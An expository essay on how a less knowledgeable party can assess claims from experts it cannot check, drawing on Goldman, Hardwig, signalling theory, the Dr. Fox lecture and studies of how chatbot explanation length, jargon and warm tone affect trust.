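# How a Weaker Party Can Verify Claims It Cannot Evaluate

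## What the weaker party lacks, and what it can still use

An epistemic asymmetry is a gap between a speaker and an audience in knowledge, reasoning ability or skill at persuasion that bears on the claim at issue. Patients face one when a doctor recommends surgery, as do jurors listening to a forensic chemist and people supervising AI systems that outperform them. The weaker party has to decide what to believe about something it cannot judge for itself. Philosophers have long worked on this problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from an impostor, and concludes that they cannot.

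The question comes up because Critias, his partner in the conversation, has defined temperance as a kind of knowledge about knowledge, which would let the temperate person find out who knows what. Socrates objects that each branch of knowledge has its own subject, and that the subject of medicine is health and disease. Anyone who wants to test a doctor must therefore ask whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether the treatment is right. Only another doctor can do that, just as craftsmen can usually judge others in their own craft. Critias himself passes Socrates off as a doctor at the start of the dialogue. Socrates recognizes what people lose by this limit. A little later he describes, as a dream, a life in which no false pilot, doctor or general goes undetected, and people are healthier and safer at sea and in war.

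### Four gaps

Someone facing a false doctor has several disadvantages at once. It helps to consider them separately because each can occur without the others.

The simplest thing a weaker party can lack is information. A juror did not see the robbery, but the eyewitness did. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) compares the layperson's position with the juror's. The juror's reasoning is sound, and she would know as much as the witness if she had stood on the same street corner. She can still learn a good deal about the witness, such as whether other people place him at the scene and how good his eyesight is.

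More information would not close a gap in reasoning ability. For example, Hardwig writes in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that he believes relativity physics is correct but cannot read the books and articles that support it. After a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus", he suspects that no amount of study would change this.

Skill at persuasion is a separate advantage, since a speaker can have it without knowing anything the audience does not. If two drivers see the same collision from the same distance and a lawyer rehearses one of them before the trial, that driver will probably sound better informed. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, points out that such coaching has almost no limit when the audience cannot follow the content, because a good coach would train an expert to respond confidently to every objection, even those the expert cannot answer.

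Finally, the speaker and the audience may want different things. A homeowner wants a high price for the house, and the real estate agent wants one too, but much less strongly. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, the selling agent ends up with about 1.5 percent of the price. An extra $10,000 on the price therefore earns the agent $150, for perhaps another week or two of advertising and showings. This gives the agent a reason to describe a middling offer as a good one.

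Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, compared houses that agents sold for clients with houses that agents sold for themselves. They studied 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, of which roughly 3,300 were of agents' own houses. After controlling for a wide range of housing characteristics, they found that agents' own houses sold for about 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer. Agents presumably know the market equally well in both kinds of sale, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of their interests. However, agents may own houses that are better in ways the listings do not record, or may be more patient sellers than most people. Levitt and Syverson also found larger distortions where the agent's informational advantage was larger, a pattern that unrecorded quality would not obviously produce.

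The client risks being misled because the agent both knows more and has different interests. A client who knew the market as well as the agent could turn down a low offer whatever the agent said. If the agent had the client's interests at heart, the client's ignorance would do little damage, because the agent would make up for it. Guerrero calls such cases "strategic expertise contexts". In them, both sides know which one is the expert, and the expert's interests differ enough from the other's to give some ground for doubt. His examples include lawyers and clients, politicians and voters, and specialist employees and their managers. He suspects that people are in strategic situations of some sort most of the time, though he admits that nobody has good data on this.

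Hardwig argued that an expert's bias matters less to fellow experts, because they can test the argument themselves and will discover the bias. A layman who cannot test the argument has much more reason to ask what the expert stands to gain.

A speaker with the right interests can still be wrong, as when a devoted doctor misdiagnoses. Guerrero therefore asks separately whether someone is an expert, whether they are sincere, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true, since a sincere expert may have a bias and not know it.

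### Reasons at second hand

Hardwig's main concern was more general than bias. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding, but he had no evidence for either belief. He was a novice in both fields, meaning that he could not use his own opinions in those fields to judge claims made in them. An expert has many true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions in it. A reputed expert is someone people believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. A novice has not carried out the inquiry behind an expert's claim and lacks the training to do so. If shown the results, a novice could not tell how good they were and might not understand them at all.

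Hardwig nevertheless thought that the novice's belief could be rational, provided the novice has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Denying this would have the odd consequence that people become less rational as their society learns more, because each person holds the evidence for a smaller part of what they believe.

Hardwig was nearly as pessimistic as Socrates about whether a novice could get these second-hand reasons. He thought he might catch a few of the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, but he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that his own doctor was incompetent. Consulting other doctors would only extend his reliance to more people. In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig described such trust as at least partly blind, even between scientists. Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014) summarizes Hardwig's argument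 that researchers in different specialties often cannot establish that their colleagues are trustworthy, that cheats escape detection too often for self-interest to keep everyone honest, and that the formal safeguards against fraud are weak. A scientific community, in the words Kappel quotes, "has no alternative to trust".

Goldman replied that "blind" is too strong. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion (R) may still have other reasons (R*) for thinking that the expert's reasons are good, or better than a rival's. Hardwig's formula leaves room for R*, so the two philosophers disagree less about the logic than about how available such reasons are to novices. Goldman thinks that novices can sometimes get them, though he does not say that it is easy.

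R and R* correspond to two kinds of evidence. Direct evidence bears on the claim itself, and indirect evidence bears on whether the claim's source is likely to be right. For the stalling car, wear inside the carburetor is direct evidence. Examples of indirect evidence are that the mechanic's earlier repairs have held and that she makes no money on this repair.

Novices get little out of direct evidence because so much of it reaches them in what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which belong to the expert's field and which novices cannot verify from personal knowledge. Sometimes the vocabulary is unfamiliar, and sometimes novices understand the statement but have no way to judge whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside the expert's field, and novices may be able to find out whether they are true. An expert's argument usually contains both kinds. Even a novice who accepted all the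 premises might not know how strongly they supported the conclusion.

A statement can move from one class to the other, however. Goldman's example is the prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. This was esoteric to ordinary people in the year 2000, who could only have guessed whether it was true. On the day, anyone outdoors in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. The same goes for the claim that a certain treatment will fix a broken air conditioner or make a sick patient well.

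Socrates' argument looks weakest here. He assumed that judging a doctor's treatment always takes medical knowledge. It usually does before the treatment, but afterwards anyone can see whether the patient recovered. The novice also needs some idea of how untreated patients fare, since many of them get better anyway.

Some philosophers still side with Hardwig. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, describe a defense that Miller published in 2015. Scientists often announce discoveries based on defective evidence, and hearers cannot tell these announcements from sound ones. A hearer may have exactly the same indirect evidence about the speaker in both cases, yet gains knowledge only when the announcement is sound, so the difference must lie with the speaker. This seems right as an argument about knowledge. But a novice who has to act must decide how confident to be,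 and should be equally confident in both cases, to a degree that depends on how often such announcements hold up.

### How much a source's word is worth

Hearing that an expert has evidence for a claim can reasonably change a layman's estimate of whether the claim is true, even though it doesn't strengthen the expert's case. Hardwig denied that such second-hand reasons are evidence for the claim, because the case for it is no stronger after the layman hears of the expert's evidence than it was before. The likelihood ratio gives the size of the change in the layman's estimate. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update, the layman multiplies the odds he gave the claim beforehand by this ratio.

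Suppose one in five cars that stall like Hardwig's needs a rebuilt carburetor, so the odds start at 1 to 4. A mechanic then says this car needs one. The owner's conclusion should depend on how often the mechanic would say so if the car needed the rebuild, and how often if it didn't.

| Mechanic | Says so when the car needs it | Says so when it does not | Likelihood ratio | Owner's confidence afterwards |
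|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| Recommends it to everyone | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Recommends it at random | 40% | 40% | 1 | 20% |
| Equally likely to be the first or the second | 95% | 55% | 1.7 | 30% |

A source who would say the same thing whether or not it were true has a ratio of 1, so the owner who listens stays at 20 percent. The mechanic who recommends a rebuild to everyone may know which cars need it, but his knowledge doesn't affect what he says, so he is no more informative than a fraud who knows nothing about engines. The random mechanic illustrates Goldman's point about followers who echo a leader's opinions. Even if they sometimes disagree with him, their agreement is worthless if they are as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right.

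The last row is the realistic one, since owners seldom know what kind of mechanic they have. If the chance that the mechanic is honest falls from certain to even, the owner's confidence falls by more than half, from 69 percent to 30, because nearly all the unnecessary recommendations come from the dishonest mechanic, and the owner cannot tell which mechanic a recommendation came from. The same arithmetic applies to how a person speaks. If the coached driver would sound equally sure whether his account was accurate or mistaken, his sounding sure also has a ratio of 1.

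The owner can use three resources without learning to repair cars. The first is evidence about the source, which helps her work out which row of the table she is in. She can ask former customers, look at qualifications and find out who profits from the repair; Goldman sorts such evidence into five kinds. The second is tests of the claim that need no expertise. If the mechanic fits a borrowed carburetor and the car still stalls on the way round the block, she has learned something about the car that hardly depends on the mechanic's honesty. The third is arrangements that give the mechanic a reason to be honest. For instance, she can pay one garage a fixed fee for the diagnosis and take the repair to another, so that the first garage has nothing to gain from recommending work the car does not need.

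## Being credible and appearing credible

The value of the mechanic's word depends on how much he knows and whether he reports it honestly. A source is credible in this sense when it is competent and honest on the particular question. The car owner can't observe either quality in the mechanic, but she can see his framed certificate and tidy workshop and hear him answer without hesitating. His apparent credibility consists of how she interprets cues like these, which could all disappear without changing what he knows about carburetors.

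Goldman draws this distinction for competence by contrasting experts with reputed experts. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, notes that reputation and expertise can each exist without the other, as charlatans and unrecognized geniuses show. He also discusses the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them. A listener who judged mathematicians by how well they justified their results would have rejected Ramanujan, even though he was one of the best.

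The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, similarly distinguishes trust, which an audience gives, from trustworthiness, which a speaker has or lacks. She thinks we should aim for trust in those who deserve it rather than more trust in general, because people who come to trust a crooked mechanic are worse off.

An audience still has to infer from the cues whether a speaker is credible. Edward Craig, whom Goldman cites, uses the term "indicator properties" for the features an inquirer looks for to judge whether an informant will tell the truth.

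### When a cue carries information

A cue carries information only if competent and honest speakers show it more often than other speakers do. Once speakers know what the audience looks for, the others will copy the cue unless something stops them. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out what could stop them. The cue must be harder for the others to produce, and the reward must be large enough to make it worthwhile only for the competent and honest. Spence's main example was education. In his simplest model, schooling doesn't make workers more productive, but employers are still right to pay educated workers more, because only the more productive workers find schooling worth the trouble.

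Suppose three-quarters of the mechanics in a town are competent. Over a few years, customers will pay $10,000 more to a mechanic they know to be competent than to one they know to be incompetent. The local trade association offers a certificate to anyone who passes its exam. A competent mechanic can pass after a little revision, at a cost of $4,000 in fees and lost work. An incompetent one would need months of cramming and several attempts, which would cost him $15,000. He would lose $5,000 by getting the certificate, so he doesn't try, and customers can rely on it.

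Then somebody starts selling the exam questions, and the incompetent mechanic's cost drops to $5,000.

| | Reward for being certified | Cost to a competent mechanic | Cost to an incompetent mechanic | Who gets certified | Chance that a certified mechanic is competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | $10,000 | $4,000 | $15,000 | Competent mechanics only | 100% |
| After the leak | $7,500 | $4,000 | $5,000 | Everyone | 75% |

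The reward falls after the leak because customers notice that everyone has the certificate, so they pay certified mechanics for a three-in-four chance of competence. But they still assume that a mechanic without the certificate is incompetent. Going without it would cost a mechanic $7,500, so competent and incompetent mechanics both keep paying for it. The certificate's likelihood ratio has fallen to 1, which leaves the customer with the 75 percent she started with. Real credentials usually fall between a perfect signal and a useless one. If only one in five incompetent mechanics gets the questions, a certified mechanic is competent about 94 percent of the time.

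An expensive signal is informative only if it would cost an incompetent or dishonest person more than a credible one. A marble reception desk costs a quack as much as it costs a good surgeon, so it doesn't help patients tell them apart. A promise that costs little to make can be informative if it is expensive to break. A mechanic who offers a refund if the car still stalls will seldom have to pay when the carburetor really was at fault, while one who recommends the same repair to everybody would have to pay often.

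Goldman reports the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there was in the days of the sophists and still is in adversarial legal systems. Without coaching, people who know a subject may find it easier to stay composed under questioning than people who don't. But a coach will train either for the same fee, and clients with a weaker case have more reason to pay it. Goldman accepts that quick, smooth answers may suggest that an expert has already thought about the objections, but he calls them problematic indicators because they can be coached.

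### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested how far a speaker's manner alone could make him credible. They hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, and gave him a false biography as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an expert in applying mathematics to human behavior. According to Armstrong (1980), Fox gave a talk called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" three times, to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. The hour-long talk consisted of double talk, contradictions, irrelevant jokes and references to unrelated topics. Half an hour of discussion followed, and nobody realized that the talk was nonsense.

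According to the statistics magazine *Significance*, everyone in an audience of psychiatrists and psychologists said on a questionnaire that Fox had stimulated their thinking, and 90 percent said that he had organized his material well.

The study had no comparison group that heard a sensible lecture, so it could not show whether real content would have earned better ratings. Some of the questions also had little to do with content, since a person can truthfully find a meaningless talk interesting.

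Ware and Reed Williams then ran experiments that varied content and delivery separately. In one, which *Discover* magazine describes, 207 students watched a lecture, rated it and took a 26-item test. When the delivery was dull, students gave lower ratings to lectures with less content, but when it was lively, their ratings hardly depended on content. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes a later experiment with three levels of content, in which Williams and Ware told some students in advance that there would be a test. Again, the ratings of the lively lectures did not reflect how much the lecturer had covered.

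However, the 207 students also scored higher on the test after a lively lecture than after a dull one. A lively manner is therefore a fair sign that students will learn whatever the lecturer has to teach. It does not show whether he has anything to teach, and it seems to stop the audience from noticing when he has nothing to teach.

Forty years after the original study, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original video to several new groups of students to test whether the high ratings had another explanation, such as a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items, ignorance of the subject or respect for a supposed world authority. Every group gave high ratings. The students enjoyed the lecture, but when Peer and Babad asked them directly whether they had learned anything, they did not think they had.

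This weakens the usual moral of the story. An audience that praises a speaker may still have a fairly good idea that it learned nothing from him, and may admit this if asked.

### Length, jargon and a friendly tone

AI systems produce explanations on request and can easily make them longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how such explanations affect readers. Their 301 participants saw questions with a language model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants did not know the subjects well enough to judge for themselves. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers to those same questions were right 39 percent of the time.

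Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 or 60 percent. For the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers, the figure was 75 to 78 percent. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers could not get from the text.

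In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Responses with no explanation gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", in about nine words. Short explanations were typically 24 to 34 words long, and long ones 64 to 115. People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score was 57 percent with no explanation and 54 percent with a long one. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the expressions of certainty without regard to whether the model was right, but they did this equally at every length. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are old by now, but the effect of length is mostly due to how people read explanations.

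Technical vocabulary can also make a bad explanation more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo report nine experiments with 6,698 people in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. One question was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. A circular answer, that crushing candy can produce light, did not impress people much. They liked it better when it also mentioned colliding leptons, although they did not find it easier to understand. Invented terms, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", had the same effect. Jargon did not make complete explanations, which set out each step between cause and effect, more satisfying.

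Cruz and Lombrozo think that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. This assumption is reasonable when the expert is honest and probably has a reason for using the term, but a bluffer can easily exploit it. A simple, partial remedy is to have people write their own explanation of the same thing. When Cruz and Lombrozo asked participants to do this, the participants lowered their ratings of circular explanations that contained jargon.

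In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar found that people judged false health information more credible when a chatbot was more conversational. The 477 participants thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a prepared set and received a false answer in a more or less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style makes people less likely to think of the chatbot as a machine that lacks human judgment.

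The experiment also varied what people could do about their doubts. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second had to press a verification button before going on, a third could press it if they wished, and a fourth had no such tool. Nearly half of those who had the choice pressed the button. The warning icon on its own did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Some of those who pressed it voluntarily may have been suspicious already, so their lower trust may not be entirely due to the button.

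Every answer in this experiment was false, so the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or just more trusting of both. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used both kinds of answer. Each of their 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. The chatbot was warm for some participants and neutral for others. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one.

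Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Some checked regardless of the context, and others accepted answers by default. Those who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not.

In both studies, the researchers could choose the chatbot's tone without changing whether its answers were right. Spence's condition fails here because a friendly tone is no harder for the system to produce when it is wrong than when it is right. Tone may even mislead people if developers train a model on how much people like its answers, because that training directly rewards appearance.

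### Clarity as a reason to stop checking

All these cues affect how much people believe a claim. Nguyen (2021), in *The seductions of clarity*, worries more about how they affect whether people go on to examine it.

People have limited time and attention, so they can rarely investigate a practical question completely and need a rough signal that they have thought about it enough. Nguyen suggests that the feeling of clarity often serves as this signal. People keep looking while they are confused and move on when something seems clear. But they can feel that they understand something when they don't, so anyone who can produce that feeling can get an audience to stop inquiring before it finds the flaws.

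Part of the feeling is the ease of taking in a statement. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe a statement that is familiar or in a legible typeface. Nguyen notes that this habit is not foolish, and Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach have argued that ease is a useful guide to truth as long as people encounter more true statements than false ones. Ease is a less reliable guide when someone designs false statements to be easy to take in.

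Ease alone might not be enough to end an important inquiry, so Nguyen also considers how someone could imitate the whole experience of understanding. People who understand a subject see how its parts connect. They can classify new cases, explain them quickly and pass the explanations on to others. A manipulator can offer a system of ideas that makes its followers feel that they are doing all this. Nguyen's main example is a conspiracy theory. Once someone accepts that a hidden group controls the press and the universities, they can easily explain all sorts of puzzling events, as well as why any expert disagrees. Nguyen quotes the flat-earth filmmaker Mark Sargent, who said that believers feel they have "a better handle on life and the universe".

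A manipulator has two advantages over an honest teacher. The manipulator's system only has to seem clear for long enough to stop people from looking further. The manipulator can also leave out complications that would make the system seem less clear. An honest teacher has to include these to be accurate.

Nguyen thinks this danger can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. Institutions often have good reasons for reducing a complicated matter to a number, as the Human Development Index does with a country's quality of life, but the resulting ranking can still feel more final than it should. The danger is smaller where mistakes are obvious to everyone. If engineers use a clear but false theory of bridges, the bridges fall down, whereas a false theory about morality or the causes of a social problem may never be tested so conclusively.

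Nguyen presents the claim that clarity ends inquiry as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work, and the studies above only partly support it. The research on ease is about what people accept, which is not quite the same as when they stop looking. Dr. Fox's later audiences enjoyed a polished talk without feeling that they had learned from it, so polish does not always produce a sense of understanding. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, whether people checked an answer depended more on their habits than on the answer itself. However, that experiment varied warmth, not clarity, and the people who never checked would be easy targets for Nguyen's manipulator.

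### Confidence after a mistake

Audiences can still learn from some cues once a speaker's mistakes come to light. A speaker is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, studied how people respond to witnesses who turn out to be badly calibrated.

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript, in which a key witness was either certain or unsure and either did or did not make a mistake about when a thief had left the victim's room. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no mistake, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one. In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who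 gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own actions earlier that day, and then favored the other.

A rational juror could reason in the same way. Suppose a witness who says she is certain is equally likely to be careful or a bluffer. When certain, a careful witness is right 95 percent of the time and a bluffer only 50 percent. The juror should give her next statement a 72.5 percent chance of being true. Another witness says he is only fairly sure, and witnesses like him are right 70 percent of the time, so the juror should trust the first witness slightly more. The juror then learns that each has made one mistake. A bluffer is ten times as likely as a careful witness to be wrong when certain, so the first witness is now probably a bluffer, and the chance that her next statement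 is true falls to 54 percent. The second witness had allowed for mistakes, so the chance that his next statement is true stays at 70 percent.

In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney again found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which witness people believed. They think people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they have no other information, and stop doing so when they learn how well the speaker's confidence matches the facts. People seem to learn this skill. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults found badly calibrated informants less credible, but children aged five and six did not.

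An AI developer could make a system's expressions of doubt informative by matching them in advance to the system's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which a model's wording happened to match its confidence. In those cases, readers estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reader who sees only the wording still has to trust that someone has matched it to the model's confidence.

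Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications* summarizes a review in which John Wixted and Gary Wells found that an eyewitness's confidence is informative when the witness first identifies a suspect. By the time of the trial, coaching and repeated identifications may have inflated that confidence, yet courts have often listened to the later statement.

To expose bad calibration, the audience must also be able to recognize a mistake. The students could catch the witness in the first transcript because the victim had given a different time for the thief's departure, and comparing two times takes no expertise. If the audience can't check anything a speaker says, a bluffer can sound certain without losing credibility.

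## Choosing between experts without being one

Suppose one surgeon tells a patient with back pain that an operation will help, and another tells her that it won't. She can't read the scans herself. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem, in which a novice has to decide which of two apparent experts to trust more when their claims conflict.

Surgeons can assess each other more easily than a patient can assess them. A third surgeon can compare what her colleagues say about spines with what she already believes, then ask those whose views match hers about people she knows less well. The patient can't do this because he has no opinions about spines to start from. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to, but as Goldman points out, that principle gives the patient equal reason to believe both surgeons.

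Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could favor one expert over the other: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, though they raise their own problems. The other four also don't require the patient to judge the operation, but each requires her to know something else.

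### Arguments and rebuttals

The patient might ask the two surgeons to discuss her case in front of her. Even if she can't tell whether their premises are true, she may notice that the first surgeon answers everything the second says, while the second never answers the first. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. The patient can infer that the first surgeon probably knows more about the question and is therefore more likely to be right.

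To use this evidence, she has to recognize when a reply answers an objection, which is sometimes easy. In a 2011 paper, *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagines an evolution denier who claims that there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist responds by describing a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier just repeats the claim. A listener can see that this is not an answer without knowing any paleontology.

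Anderson adds that the denialist could have replied that two of the animals in the series were reptiles. Many listeners wouldn't have known this was false, and it would have looked like a proper rebuttal. A speaker who makes things up can therefore seem better at arguing than an honest expert who concedes a good point.

Goldman says he does not mean mere debating skill, but a novice may be unable to tell the difference. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. So the patient also needs some idea of how much each speaker has rehearsed. Two surgeons who discuss a case for ten minutes probably haven't rehearsed, so it is informative if one of them runs out of answers. Running out of answers is much less informative in a televised debate with a professional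 advocate.

### How much a second opinion adds

The patient could also ask more surgeons. American courts have long used agreement among experts in a similar way. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test for scientific testimony was whether its underlying principle had "gained general acceptance" in its field, and judges may still consider general acceptance as one criterion.

Let H be the claim that the operation will help, and suppose the patient starts at 50 percent. The first surgeon, X, would assert H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. His word has a likelihood ratio of 4, which moves her odds from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A second surgeon, Y, then agrees with him. Goldman shows that the likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is the product of two parts:

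P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false)

× P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

The first part is 4. The second depends on how Y came to agree.

| Second surgeon | Agrees if the operation will help | Agrees if it will not | Second part of the ratio | Patient's confidence after both opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
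| Copies the first surgeon half the time and otherwise works independently | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Always copies the first surgeon | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

A surgeon who always copies another adds no evidence, so a small group of surgeons can outweigh a large one. Suppose two surgeons independently recommend an operation and ten advise against it, but nine of the ten are only repeating the tenth. If the three surgeons who did their own work are each right 80 percent of the time, and the patient started at even odds, the evidence favors the operation by 4 to 1, and the patient should be 80 percent confident that it will help.

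A patient with opinions from two surgeons needs to know how they reached them. Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add to the first. The second surgeon may have worked from separate evidence, or she may have heard the first surgeon's reasons, looked for flaws that he had missed and found none. In the second case her opinion depends partly on his, but she could have caught a mistake in his reasoning.

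The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts' opinions are independent unless they had evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often share teachers or other influences.

Levy thinks novices can rarely judge when experts depend on each other too much. Scientists have to rely on their colleagues. Most papers have several authors who often could not do each other's work, and a biologist takes much of evolutionary theory on trust. How much deference is reasonable varies by field, and only people who know the field can tell when it has gone too far. People who reject a consensus can exploit this by calling the consensus groupthink, as climate contrarians do.

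### Followers who choose their leader

Goldman's two main examples of worthless agreement are a guru with slavish followers and a rumor that people pass on without checking. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, calls the idea behind these examples the non-independence principle and argues that it is not true in general. He argues that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he finds the two examples unconvincing.

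The principle can fail when followers choose whom to follow. Suppose the patient thinks the first surgeon is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 80 percent of the time, or one who guesses. When he recommends the operation, her confidence that it will help rises from 50 to 65 percent. She then learns that a younger surgeon, who repeats everything he says, looked around before choosing him as a mentor. The younger surgeon had a 60 percent chance of choosing him if he was good but only 20 percent if he was a guesser. The younger surgeon's choice makes it 75 percent likely that he is good, which raises the patient's confidence in the operation to 72.5 percent.

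Goldman's algebra still holds here. The younger surgeon is more likely to be one of the first surgeon's followers when he is right than when he is wrong, so the second part of the ratio is above 1. Her agreement therefore has some value as evidence, even though she never contradicts him. The spread of a rumor can also be evidence if people pass on only the rumors that fit what they know.

Coady also finds some truth in Goldman's principle, drawing on economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another, see what earlier people chose, and make the same choice. Once the first few trainees have picked the same mentor, the next may sensibly ignore her own impression of him and join them. From then on, additional followers give the patient no further evidence of how good the mentor is. Coady ends with a qualified defense of treating the number of supporters as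 evidence.

### Credentials

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A medical board certifies a surgeon when she has mastered the methods and facts that the board considers fundamental. If the board is wrong about them, its certificate only shows that she shares its errors. Making the exam very demanding doesn't solve this problem, since an association of astrologers could do the same. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically doubtful despite their credentials.

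The patient therefore needs to know which institutions deserve trust and what their certificates cover. She might instead ask her family doctor which surgeon he would choose for himself, but then she needs to have found a good family doctor.

Credentials help rule people out, but they help less once both sides have them, which is common in long-running disputes. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who allied himself with campaigns to cast doubt on established science.

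### Interests and biases

If one surgeon owns a share in the clinic that would perform the operation and the other has nothing to gain either way, the patient has good reason to trust the second more. Goldman notes that novices can often find out about experts' interests more easily than about other things.

He cites a 1999 paper in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5 percent of those funded by pharmaceutical companies.

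These figures don't show how far a patient should discount a company's study. Companies may have interpreted their results too generously or left unfavorable ones unpublished, which would be reasons for doubt. But they may also have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising, in which case more of their favorable conclusions would be correct. To choose between these explanations, the patient would have to know how companies decide what to fund and publish.

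Choosing between experts is harder when both have interests that could bias them. Levy points out that many climate scientists depend on grants and care about prestige, so their opponents can accuse them of bias too. He doesn't think the two sides are equally compromised, but he doubts that a novice who is seriously wondering whom to trust could establish that they aren't.

A whole field can also share a bias. Goldman mentions that researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. If surgeons in general favor surgery too much, the patient won't discover this by consulting more surgeons. She would have to ask someone outside the field, such as a physiotherapist, who may also be biased toward their own treatment.

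### Can laypeople do this?

Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. She thinks someone with a high school education and internet access can usually judge which scientists to trust, and she gives them four things to assess.

Anderson's first criterion is expertise, which she ranks on a scale from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders of the field in question. The second is honesty, which is doubtful if a scientist has a conflict of interest or has misrepresented opponents. The third is responsibility, which scientists show by submitting their work to peer review, sharing their data and responding to objections. Finally, laypeople should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. She advises accepting a consensus even if a few scientists dissent, and suspending judgment if there isn't one yet.

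These checks take more skill than they seem to. To check for a scientific consensus, for example, a layperson may have to find surveys of the relevant scientists and judge whether the questions were slanted and whether the right people answered them, which few high schools teach students to do.

Anderson's scale ranks individual scientists, but sometimes institutions disagree, as they did in Ghana during the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2014. The country's Food and Drugs Authority approved trials of two vaccines, and the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, which includes eminent scientists, objected that one of the trials was unsafe. The public could not easily find out whose expertise lay behind each statement. Most people heard about the dispute on radio and television or from newspapers, amid rumors that the trials would spread the disease. They could not simply suspend judgment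 either, because somebody had to decide whether the trials should go ahead. Parliament suspended the trials and approved them five months later, but they never took place.

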